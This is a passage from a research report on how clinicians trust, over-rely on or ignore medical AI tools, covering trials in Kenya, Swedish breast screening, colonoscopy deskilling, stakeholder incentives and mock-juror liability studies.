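Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, while those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference much smaller than ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

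These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Xu and colleagues. GPT-4 alone scored 87% in the trial, so a physician who moved towards its answers would usually do better. Xu and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the AI was wrong. Seeing AI advice first could help on average and still make the AI's errors harder to catch. If so, the best order would depend on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors cause.

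The trial also wasn't a fair test of an independent second opinion, because the AI received the physician's answers before giving its own. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 14 cases when it went second, but in only one when it went first. The physician's answers sometimes influenced the AI even when it was told to ignore them, so it could repeat a doctor's mistake instead of correcting it. Designers could avoid this by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answers.

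The AI sometimes made answers worse, whether physicians consulted it before or after answering. Among physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues had encouraged all the physicians to challenge the AI and reminded them that it could be wrong.

The design of the software may still matter more than the order. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues that used the same cases, giving doctors ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve their scores, even though the AI alone did about as well as in the later trial. Everett and colleagues credit their customised system for the improvement. They may be right, but 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the later ones. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to the ordinary or the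 customised version would show whether the customisation made the difference.

Zewe describes another possible workflow, in which the doctor offers a diagnosis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. This might preserve her independent judgement, but the alternatives could also lead her to abandon a correct diagnosis.

### What training would have to teach

Training has less evidence behind it than the other remedies. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe proposals that Naiseh's team developed with eight clinicians. The proposals include training, suggestions that challenge clinicians' habits, and a step that requires clinicians to confirm a decision before it takes effect. These are design ideas, and their effects on patient care are unknown.

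The experiments with the public suggest that practice alone isn't enough. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that people's trust became better calibrated over 15 predictions, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were right. Li and colleagues did give people feedback, but people learned to doubt the AI in general. Training might work better if it grouped practice cases by type, so that a doctor learns that a program does well on ordinary films but badly on those taken after lung surgery. Both groups would have to include enough correct outputs, or she might learn only to reject all the program's outputs for surgical patients.

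Gurney and colleagues think that people learn when to rely on a system more from seeing how it performs than from explanations. Their participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better. A hospital that judged its training by asking staff whether they understood the AI could therefore miss an improvement in their decisions.

### What the positions gain and lose

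People who would leave a proven system unchecked can cite Everett and colleagues' trial, in which physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone, even though the system was designed to make them compare its reasoning with theirs. The skin-disease study also supports Durán and Jongsma's view that a doctor can benefit from an output without an explanation. But if performance on similar past cases helps people decide, a good overall record omits useful information. A defender of unchecked use could accept this and have the software flag for review only patients like those it has often got wrong.

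Visual explanations failed to protect clinicians from biased advice, which gives defenders of distrust a good reason to demand proper testing before anyone relies on a system. A vendor can't make up for missing evidence by adding a heat map. The results give less support to remaining generally suspicious of a system after it has passed those tests, since Li and colleagues' warnings made people reject good advice along with bad.

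The study of similar past cases helps advocates of calibrated trust the most, because it supports their claim that trust should vary between patients. But two of their usual methods fell short, since publishing an overall accuracy figure didn't improve decisions and showing examples in advance didn't improve calibration. To get clinicians to trust a system to the right degree, advocates will probably have to give them information at the moment of decision, which means persuading vendors and hospitals to collect it.

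Those who would aim for something other than trust can point out that people sometimes made better decisions without trusting a system more or feeling they understood it. For Hanhart and Zohar, who want clinicians to keep checking, the evidence on committing first is encouraging but incomplete. A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis first has made at least one independent judgement, but she also needs time to do this for every patient and a second opinion that doesn't simply copy her answer.

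## Whether over-reliance or non-use does patients more harm

So far, this report has treated every wrong decision as equally harmful. A doctor who rejects ten of the AI's correct answers and fixes ten wrong ones causes as many errors as she prevents, but her patients may still end up better or worse off if one kind of mistake is more dangerous than the other. To decide how sceptical its clinicians should be, a hospital needs some idea of how much harm each kind of mistake does.

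### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose again that an AI is right for 900 of 1,000 patients and that a clinician catches half of its 100 errors. When all errors counted equally, her checking improved on always deferring only if she rejected fewer than about 5.6% of the AI's correct answers. Now let *w* be the harm of a wrong answer that she fails to catch, divided by the harm of a right answer that she rejects. Checking does less harm than always deferring if:

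*w*(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*

As before, *a* is the AI's accuracy, and *d* and *f* are the shares of its wrong and right answers that she overrides. The left side is the harm she prevents and the right side is the harm she causes.

| Harm of an uncaught wrong answer, compared with a rejected right one | Share of right answers she must stay below rejecting |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 55.6% |
| Three times as much | 16.7% |
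| The same | 5.6% |
| One third as much | 1.9% |
| One tenth as much | 0.6% |

A clinician who checks an AI's answers can be less accurate than the AI and still do her patients less harm. If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and she catches half of its errors but rejects 10% of its right answers, she makes 860 correct decisions, compared with 900 if she always defers. But if an uncaught error does three times as much harm as a rejected right answer, deferring causes 300 units of harm, while checking causes 240 (150 from the 50 errors she misses and 90 from the right answers she rejects).

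By contrast, rejecting a correct sepsis alert does more harm than following a false one. Rejecting a correct alert may leave a dying patient untreated, while following a false one often leads to a blood test and takes some of a nurse's time. If the first error does three times as much harm as the second, always deferring causes 100 units of harm, compared with 320 when the same clinician checks the alerts.

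Whether the AI reports disease matters more than the type of software. A doctor can miss disease by accepting a false report that a lung is normal or by rejecting a correct report that a lung has collapsed. A doctor who mainly fears missing disease should therefore question "normal" results fairly freely and overrule positive ones only with good reason. For each kind of answer, *a* should be the share of those answers that are correct, which can differ a lot from the program's overall accuracy.

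Most sepsis alerts are false, even from Epic's newer model. If 20 alerts in 100 are right, a nurse who follows them all responds needlessly 80 times, and one who ignores them all misses 20 cases. Following them does less harm if a missed case is more than four times as bad as a needless response. If only one alert in twelve is right, a missed case has to be more than eleven times as bad. A nurse may well be right to ignore such alerts, but she can't tell from the false-alarm rate alone.

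The harm of a needless response to a sepsis alert also depends on whether the protocol calls for examining the patient more closely or giving fluids. A hospital therefore can't set one weight for all such alerts, and it needs evidence about what happens to patients when clinicians follow or ignore advice.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers provide most of its care. They complete a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor present. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its medical record system. It sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem the model finds.

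Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested such a system in 16 clinics. They randomised 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients, because a clinician who had learned something from using the AI could apply it to patients in the control group. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures in the 14 days after each patient enrolled. A failure meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

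Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result is good evidence that the AI helped or harmed patients overall.

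The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. They could largely rule out a benefit that big, but not a smaller one. Their estimates ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group were hospitalized or died, far too few for a useful comparison. Detecting a modest difference in these outcomes could take more than 100,000 patients.

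The AI seemed to improve the clinicians' work. When physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans were about 1.7 times as high if clinicians had the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in several decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment or whether clinicians diagnosed malnutrition in children. Clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes more than in the care.

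Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, offers another explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many people who visit a primary-care clinic have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better reasoning may barely change how many recover. Two weeks may also be too short to see benefits such as those of finding high blood pressure earlier.

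An average difference near zero could also occur if the AI helped some patients and harmed others. To find out, researchers have to look at what clinicians did with particular pieces of advice.

### What clinicians did with the advice

Before the trial, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared Penda clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't, across 39,849 visits. Physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI funded the study, recruited the reviewers, helped analyse the results and employs several of the authors. The reviewers didn't know which clinicians had the AI, which gives some protection against bias.

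The published figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI and 49% with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those treated without the AI and 3.8% of those treated with it said they weren't feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than four in ten patients. Most of the errors evidently didn't stop patients from feeling better within eight days, which makes the later trial's result less surprising.

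Clinicians took little notice of the red alerts in the first month. They had to acknowledge each one before continuing, but they left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The rate was about the same in the comparison group, where the software ran silently and Korom and colleagues counted the alerts clinicians would have received. Treatment errors that month were only 4% lower in the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

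Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 13%. This suggests that patients had been getting worse treatment because clinicians ignored the alerts, although Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts.

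A campaign like this could easily go too far. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where a clinician left a red alert about the diagnosis unresolved. In the other 54%, the clinician was apparently right to stand firm, or at least not clearly wrong. A clinician who wanted the best score would resolve every alert and give up some correct diagnoses.

Neglect of good advice was still the more common problem in the randomised trial. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 (4%). Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Most of these must have involved reasonable advice, because so few alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice.

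Over-reliance looks more worrying in a study of an earlier version of the tool. Clinicians had to click a button to use that version, and did so in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of those visits. The AI made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 (58%). The clinicians' first notes had safety problems in 547 visits, but after seeing the AI's advice they reduced the risk in only 118 (22%).

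A later audit of the most serious cases found that the AI had often endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by changing nothing, while helpful advice usually required a change of plan. The 58% and 22% therefore partly measure how reluctant clinicians were to revise what they had written, and do not show that they prefer bad advice. The audit also found that many of the serious cases were matters of judgement, and that one reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37.

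Clinicians ignored helpful advice and kept a risky plan in 362 visits, and adopted harmful advice in 67. Over-reliance would therefore have done more harm in total only if its cases were, on average, more than about five times as harmful as the cases of non-use. The reviewers found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

However, the two counts use different baselines. If a clinician ignores good advice, her patient usually gets the care he would have had without the tool. If she adopts bad advice that she wouldn't have thought of herself, the tool has made him worse off. If the baseline is no AI, the tool helped reduce a risk in 118 visits and added one in at most 67. If the baseline is perfect use of the tool, the 362 missed opportunities were the larger loss. A hospital needs the first comparison to decide whether to buy the tool and the second to decide how to train its staff.

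### Tools that doctors stop opening

Clinicians can't follow or ignore AI advice they never see. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system built from several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial included 1,138 patients across two parallel units, only one of which had the software. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

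The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. If the effect was the same every hour, a doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of her shift would have about a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight. Yesil blames fatigue, which plausibly explains the decline within a shift but less easily explains the decline over four weeks. Over that period, doctors may have lost interest in the new tool or decided that it wasn't worth the time.

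Doctors were more likely to use the software for radiology consultations, so they hadn't rejected it entirely. It's unclear whether patients were worse off when doctors didn't use it. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and the trial detected no adverse events. A tool can give appropriate advice that a competent doctor doesn't need. But doctors may most need a second opinion when they're tired at the end of a shift, and the trial was too small to detect a rare serious mistake that the software might have prevented.

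Low use is common with simpler software too. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a review of randomised trials of rule-based and AI systems, found that clinicians' adherence ranged from 17% to 74% in the five studies that measured it. The reasons for not using the systems included lack of training, which coaching might help with, as well as alert fatigue, time pressure and crashes.

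Doctors can also use a good system and gain little from it. In the best-known example, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez notes that the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of physicians, from 4 points worse to 8 points better, excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The trial is now mostly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window.

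The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions, or they may have written poor prompts and never received them. The researchers didn't test which happened, although people often cite this result as proof that doctors rejected good advice. Either way, the doctors lost points on written cases, and nobody knows how many patients the same problem would affect. In a similar experiment on over-reliance, 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when researchers planted serious errors in a language model's suggestions. Neither experiment shows how often these problems occur on a ward.

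### Where non-use has a measurable cost

Not using an AI system harms patients only if the system would have helped them, and the evidence that AI helps is strongest in breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readings. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. If the difference is real and the results apply elsewhere, a programme that screens 100,000 women without AI finds about 140 fewer cancers than it would with AI.

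The trial also measured something close to the harm of over-reliance. If radiologists had become less careful and missed cancers that the AI failed to mark, more women should have developed symptoms before their next screening. These interval cancers were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, though the difference could be due to chance. The result is reassuring, and the rate of interval cancers is much closer to what matters to patients than how often radiologists agree with planted errors.

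Radiologists may still have relied on the AI too much at times. In the eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided but only 39% when an AI had failed to mark them. Suppose an AI marks 900 of 1,000 cancers, and radiologists working alone would find 71% of both the marked and unmarked ones, or 710 in all. With the AI, they would find only 39 of the 100 unmarked cancers, but they would still find more cancers overall if they found more than about 75% of the marked ones. Over-reliance can therefore harm some women in a programme that benefits women overall, and a trial that reports only totals won't show which women were harmed.

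MASAI hasn't shown that AI saves lives, because it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. It also didn't measure overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused trouble. Some of the extra 1.4 cancers found per 1,000 women could be overdiagnosed, and those women would have been better off undiagnosed.

*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviews 20 studies, eight of which tested systems live or prospectively. Some found lower mortality among high-risk patients, and one system that detected a severe type of heart attack led to faster treatment. Most of the eight were at single hospitals, so hospitals without these systems can't assume that using them would bring the same benefit.

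### Loss of skill

Over-reliance might also harm patients years later, if doctors lose skills they no longer practise. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that automating easy cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones and erodes their expertise. The concern is reasonable, since radiologists presumably learn to recognise odd cases partly by seeing thousands of ordinary ones. But Toma and Yusupov didn't measure any clinician's skill before and after automation.

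Budzyń and colleagues did measure it, in a 2025 study of colonoscopy that Sánchez describes. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

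The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The main objection is that nobody randomised the doctors to work with or without AI, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may already have been falling. Three months is also very soon for a skill built over years to fade. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully without it. If so, they might recover quickly once they knew about the problem, whereas a loss of skill could take months of practice to repair.

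A later study could settle some of this by randomly assigning some doctors to use AI and then testing all of them without it. Sánchez searched in July and August 2026 and found no other direct evidence on whether doctors who get used to AI perform worse without it. He chose studies selectively and worked alone, so he might have missed one, but a finding that many people now treat as established seems to rest on a single study.

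Even if the fall is real, it doesn't show that patients would be better off without AI. In two randomised trials, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. A hospital that gained that much with the AI on and lost 6 points with it off would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the AI in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. Detection would be worse for patients examined when the AI was unavailable, and for later patients if the doctor moved to a hospital without it. None of these studies followed patients long enough to count bowel cancers.

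AI might also teach clinicians. In the Penda study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may instead have learned what to write to avoid triggering alerts. Penda could test this by hiding the alerts for a month from the clinicians who had been seeing them, while physicians continued to review their patients' care.

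### Harms in patients and harms on paper

Researchers have observed all three problems in real care, but they have mostly had to infer the injuries.

| | What researchers have measured in patient care | What they still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| **Following wrong advice** | Clinicians adopted harmful recommendations in 67 of 1,469 Kenyan visits; interval cancers did not rise in MASAI | That the large losses of accuracy in experiments lead to injuries on a ward |
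| **Ignoring or not opening a tool** | Clinicians kept a risky plan despite helpful advice in 362 of the same visits; radiologists found fewer cancers without AI in MASAI | That these patients became sicker or died sooner |
| **Losing skill** | Doctors found adenomas in fewer patients when working without AI | That the loss lasts, affects other specialties and leads to more cancer |

In breast screening, non-use currently looks like the greater danger, because a large trial found a benefit from using AI and no sign that over-reliance cancelled out that benefit. In Penda's clinics, ignoring good advice was much more common than following bad advice, but nobody has shown that better use would have helped more patients recover. For bedside alerts, which does more harm depends on the product and on what the protocol tells staff to do. The hundreds of hospitals that used Epic's first sepsis model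 can't assume that their nurses harmed patients by ignoring it.

More trials comparing clinicians with and without AI won't separate these harms, because each result combines the patients whom the advice helped with those whom it hurt. Penda already records each alert, what the clinician did next and, for many patients, how they felt a week later. If it also had physicians judge whether each alert was right, it could compare the patients whose clinicians followed bad advice with those whose clinicians ignored good advice. The comparison would need care, since clinicians may be more likely to overrule the software when a patient is very ill, but a hospital could use it to estimate *w* from data instead of guessing.

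## What clinicians, vendors, hospitals, regulators and patients each want from trust

A hospital's clinicians, patients and vendor could all accept that following a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, and still disagree about how much clinicians should check. In the earlier example, which used that figure, the clinician's checking reduced the total harm across 1,000 patients from 300 units to 240, so the patients should want her to check. At two minutes per check, the hospital pays for about 33 hours of her time. The vendor gains little from the checks, and it may lose a renewal if her overrides make the system look unreliable.

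| | Gains from reliance | Loses from error | Can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician** | Time, and sometimes a better decision | Reputation, and possibly a lawsuit or a complaint to her regulator | The patient and the output, but often not whether the output was right |
| **Vendor** | Sales and renewals | Reputation, and compensation if the law makes it pay | How it built and tested the system, but little of what happens at the bedside |
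| **Hospital** | Faster work and perhaps better results | Compensation, reputation and the trust of its staff | Overrides and outcomes across thousands of patients, if it records them |
| **Regulator** | Credit for letting useful products reach patients | Public confidence, if a product it cleared hurts people | The vendor's evidence and reported incidents |
| **Patient** | A faster or more accurate diagnosis | Health or life | Symptoms and how the treatment turned out, but seldom the software |

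These entries and the conclusions drawn from them here are mostly inferences from each party's position. A vendor probably wants clinicians to act on its alerts often, because hospitals have little reason to keep paying for a system that staff ignore. It probably also wants a clinician to remain responsible for each decision, because a patient who sues will then sue the clinician first. Such a vendor would benefit if clinicians relied heavily on the system while formally being required to check it carefully. But vendors also have reason to fear over-reliance, since one well-publicised death could cost them more than many lost renewals.

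A hospital may prefer uniform behaviour to good judgement, because it can audit whether nurses followed a sepsis protocol much more easily than whether Melissa Beebe was right to doubt an alert. A regulator probably worries more about over-reliance than non-use, because people can identify the patients harmed by a dangerous product it cleared, but patients who would have benefited from a product it delayed rarely find out.

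### A survival calculator for heart-pump patients

Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, asked patients and clinicians what would make them trust a planned AI calculator. The calculator was for people with advanced heart failure who are considering a left ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that helps the heart. It would predict how long a patient would survive with the pump and which complications to expect. The researchers analysed 38 interviews from 2021, with 18 patients, 14 physicians and 6 nurse coordinators at six academic medical centres.

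Patients and physicians mostly gave the same reasons for trust. Both cared most about whether the predictions were accurate and whether the data came from relevant patients. Some people in both groups wanted to know which factors drove a prediction, but nobody asked to understand the mathematics. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues therefore distinguish explaining a model's sources from explaining how it works, and suggest that developers put more effort into explaining the sources.

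The physicians set more technical conditions and disagreed about them. Some would accept accuracy of about 70%, while others wanted 90% or more. Some wanted a higher standard for the decision to implant a pump than for managing complications afterwards. One insisted on data from the current model of pump, and added that national data would be a poor guide for their clinic, which had raised one-year survival from 75% to more than 90% by managing patients differently. Another pointed out that everyone in the usual databases had received a pump, so a calculator trained on them couldn't predict what would happen if a patient declined one, which she would need to know to make her decision.

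Patients talked about whether a prediction would be right for them personally. Some said a model couldn't account for their determination to take their medicines and avoid salt. One had lived with a pump for two and a half years without trouble, but said the cable could be torn out tomorrow. A few trusted faith or hope more than any calculation, and better accuracy figures probably wouldn't change their minds.

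Physicians also wanted validation in a respected journal or the approval of colleagues, while patients gave weight to the opinion of their own clinical team. But many patients had questions of their own, so Kostick-Quenet and colleagues reject the common assumption that patients will trust a tool blindly because their team does. The interviews have two important limits. The calculator was still in early development, so people were describing how they expected to react. And 17 of the 18 patients already had a pump, so they had made the decision the calculator was meant to inform.

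### What regulators and clinicians wanted explained

Clinicians differ more from regulators than from patients, judging by a working group that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency convened. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which regulators, clinicians and data scientists examined three models that predicted heart attacks from artificial patient records.

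The regulators wanted global explanations, which describe how a model behaves across all patients. They compared the three models by their rankings of the most influential factors, and found that the rankings differed. They also wanted to know which groups of patients a model served badly, and preferred a simple model to a complex one if it performed about as well. They had little interest in why a model gave a particular patient a particular score, which makes sense because they have to approve or reject a whole product.

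The clinicians wanted to know that the model performed well and had regulatory approval, and asked for a short briefing on the clinical knowledge behind it. Because they treat one patient at a time, they also valued local explanations, which list the factors behind one patient's score. But they found the data scientists' charts confusing and too slow for a busy clinic, though the data scientists had thought the charts were simple.

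The regulators mainly wanted clinicians to be able to use local explanations safely, and a small pilot gave them reason to worry. Eight clinicians diagnosed ten artificial patients, first alone and then with a model's prediction and explanation. In five of the six cases where they had disagreed with the model, the clinicians switched to its answer, and their accuracy improved overall. But they gave up a correct diagnosis when the model wrongly rated a high-risk patient as low-risk. All eight said the explanations had made them more confident. The regulators saw signs of automation bias in these results, though a vendor could fairly present them as a success.

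### What developers would tell clinicians

*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in the Netherlands with eight hospital clinicians and eight people who develop AI for healthcare or help hospitals adopt it. The second group is the closest these studies come to a sample of vendors, though not all of its members worked for one.

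Both groups thought clinicians should be able to compare their patients with the people in the training data, which requires knowing where the data came from, how many patients they covered and whom the developers had left out. Clinicians also wanted performance figures relevant to their decisions. One pointed out that a model with an excellent AUROC could still miss too many cases or raise too many false alarms for a particular clinical question. Several wanted somebody to tell them when a model was good enough to act on, which is a judgement about acceptable harm rather than a technical fact.

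The groups disagreed about who should enforce a system's limits. The AI experts thought it safest to build the limits into the software, so that it would not make predictions for patients outside its intended population. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves whether to use the system for a given patient. One said a strict age limit would exclude the wrong patients, because some people in their sixties function like people over 80, while some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests.

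Mingels and colleagues also describe a case that supports the experts. Researchers used a Dutch tool to guide initial breast cancer treatment, although its developers had designed it to predict recurrence in women who had already finished treatment. The resulting treatment recommendations were inadequate. A locked system would have prevented this. Pop-up warnings are a possible compromise, but clinicians disagreed about those too, because they already dismiss so many.

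The AI experts admitted that they couldn't write good warnings alone, because they lacked the clinical knowledge to tell which limitations mattered. Vendors may therefore leave out a serious limitation without meaning to hide it.

### Blame for following and for overriding

Clinicians also have to consider whether they will be blamed if a decision turns out badly. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows wrong advice, or for disregarding information she had if she rejects correct advice. The law hasn't settled this, because using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatry, feared both kinds of blame. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it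 would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Another worried about a suicide-risk tool flagging a patient whose conversation with the doctor suggested otherwise.

In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, says that clinicians who use AI still owe patients a duty of care, regardless of product liability. Its schemes cover the cost of negligence claims, so a hospital doctor there may worry more about her career than her savings. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, received only eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The council investigated two of the 2025 complaints and closed the rest at an early stage.

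UK doctors may still carry too much of the blame. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, call a clinician a "liability sink" if she bears legal responsibility for faults that a system's designers could have prevented. They explain that UK product liability law dates from the 1980s and is hard to apply to AI, and that the European Union's recent reforms don't extend to the UK. An injured patient therefore has little chance of holding the developer responsible.

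For a white paper by Lawton and colleagues, diabetes and obstetrics clinicians held mock consultations with actors while a simulated AI tool gave them different kinds of help. The clinicians generally preferred a version that supplied information, such as the risk of a uterine rupture, to one that recommended a caesarean. Lawton and colleagues argue that if a doctor rejects a recommendation and the patient comes to harm, a lawyer will ask the doctor why. They want health services to avoid tools that make recommendations until the law changes.

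This proposal would protect doctors, but patients could lose the benefit of good recommendations. The protection might also be limited, since a lawyer could ask the same question about a high risk score that a doctor ignored. The MPS Foundation paid for the research. Its parent, the Medical Protection Society, defends doctors against negligence claims and has an interest in shifting liability to manufacturers. In 2026 the Society argued that doctors shouldn't automatically bear liability for tools that others developed or supplied, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. The government said it would review the proposals.

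In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

### What mock jurors punish

Few courts have ruled on such cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In one US experiment, 1,334 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to a summary by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 50.0% held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed when the AI had also missed it, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found it. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that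 missing what AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than making the same mistake without AI.

Agreeing with the AI only partly protected the radiologist, since half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist when the AI had made the same mistake. Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When they were told that half of its alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing a flagged bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Clinicians therefore have a legal as well as a medical interest in published error rates, though vendors may not want to advertise them.

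The radiologist's workflow also affected the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second US study, in which 282 mock jurors read about a brain bleed that the AI flagged but the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty after reading the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the second reading helped only the radiologist. Reading twice might help other patients, but a hospital could also adopt it mainly as a legal defence. Bernstein acknowledges in an AJMC interview (2026) that it would lengthen reading times.

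Treatment advice is different because either choice can harm the patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) studied such a case in the United States and Germany. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. The doctor had given either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, while US courts commonly leave the decision to a jury.

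| Average rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,202 US adults** | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| **248 German physicians** | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| **1,358 German adults** | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

The AI's agreement raised the US adults' ratings by about 0.4 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. The German physicians rated a nonstandard dose much lower if the AI had advised against it, but the smaller difference for the standard dose could be due to chance. Among the German public, the AI's agreement clearly raised ratings only when the doctor gave the standard dose.

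Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from following AI, even when it recommends nonstandard care. Their US results match those of Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), an earlier US experiment that used the same scenario. But both studies used a single invented cancer case, and real jurors hear evidence from both sides. All the average reasonableness ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant thought even the least popular decision was fairly reasonable.

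### How blame distorts calibration

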